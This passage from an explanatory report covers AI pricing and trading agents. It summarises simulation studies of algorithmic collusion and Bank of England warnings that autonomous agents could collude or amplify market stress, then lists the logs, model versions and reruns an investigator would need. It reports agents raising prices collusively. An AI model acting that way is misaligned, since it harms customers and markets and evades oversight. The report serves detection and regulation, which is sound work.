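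Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, place the responsibility on the people who configure the agents. They simulated two designers, each choosing a Q-learning agent's learning rate, exploration rate and patience from 1,000 possible combinations, and ran each of the one million pairings 40 times. In the only pairing where neither designer could gain by changing only their own agent's settings, prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive prices required settings that no designer would have chosen independently. They conclude that such prices are evidence of explicit collusion between designers, or of one company configuring both agents.

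If this holds in real markets, an investigator should look for emails about settings as well as for punishments. But the result comes from simple agents competing for customers who always choose the lowest price, and it assumes designers can find their best settings. The patient language-model agents that Keppo and colleagues studied also raised prices, and two sellers could easily choose patient agents independently.

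### What financial regulators are worried about

Financial regulators have a second concern besides collusion. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed AI agents in a speech called *Principals and Agents*, which the Bank of England dates to 11 November 2026. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, make markets more volatile and threaten liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy and sell. Hall had already addressed the risks of AI models to financial stability in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*

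Other statements from the Bank concentrate on agents that act alike. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, addressed the subject in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June 2026. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) reports her warning that agents could amplify volatility if they all respond the same way to similar prompts, and that they may need tighter regulation. In November, the committee assessed both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

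To protect market stability, a regulator may not need to distinguish coupling between agents from a common response. If a thousand agents sell the same shares in the same minute, the price falls whether they copied one another or read the same headline. Strong dependence between the agents' actions could therefore justify a stress test or a limit on trading, but not a fine for collusion. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because using more varied models would do little if the selling came from a risk rule that every firm shares.

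### The records an investigator would need

Most of the tests above need records that only the companies or their suppliers can keep. **Time-stamped inputs** are the most useful for ruling out a common driver. They should include every price, cost, news item and message that an agent received, with the times it was published and received. If shop B's agent received the new wholesale cost at 10:13 and had no access to shop A's price, the rise at 10:14 was not a reaction to A. Clock errors must be smaller than the agents' reaction times, or the order of events will be unclear.

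**Model versions** show whether two agents shared a model and when each one changed. The record should identify the exact version, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. It should also include the prompt, temperature, risk rules, tools and any memory carried over from earlier sessions. If an agent keeps learning, the company would have to save copies of it at regular intervals. A record of who chose the settings, and why, would help test whether the designers coordinated.

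**Operator identities** connect accounts to the people or companies that control them. Without them, an investigator may mistake several accounts run by one company for a conspiracy. Ownership records should also name outside pricing services and anyone who can override an agent. EU trading rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to identify the algorithm responsible for an order, but online shops generally have no such duty for prices.

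An investigator who has these records and can **rerun the agents** can test whether one agent reacted to another. For example, the investigator could give shop B's agent exactly what it received before 10:14, then change only shop A's price from $199 to $189. If B's agent chooses $199 in about 90 of 100 runs either way, A's price probably made no difference. If it chooses $199 in 90 runs with the original price but only 10 with the lower one, B was reacting to A. The investigator can also use these runs to estimate the probability of each price, which is required for the regret audit, and could do further runs to repeat the forced-deviation test with price cuts of different sizes.

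A rerun is reliable only if the copy behaves like the original agent. The provider must keep the old model available, and outside tools must return the answers they gave at the time. Some variation will still remain, so the investigator should first check that the copy usually reproduces the agent's recorded actions when nothing has changed. Companies would also need to make any later changes to the logs detectable, for example by depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's file with a third party when they create it. Otherwise, a company under investigation could supply a more competitive agent than the one it used.
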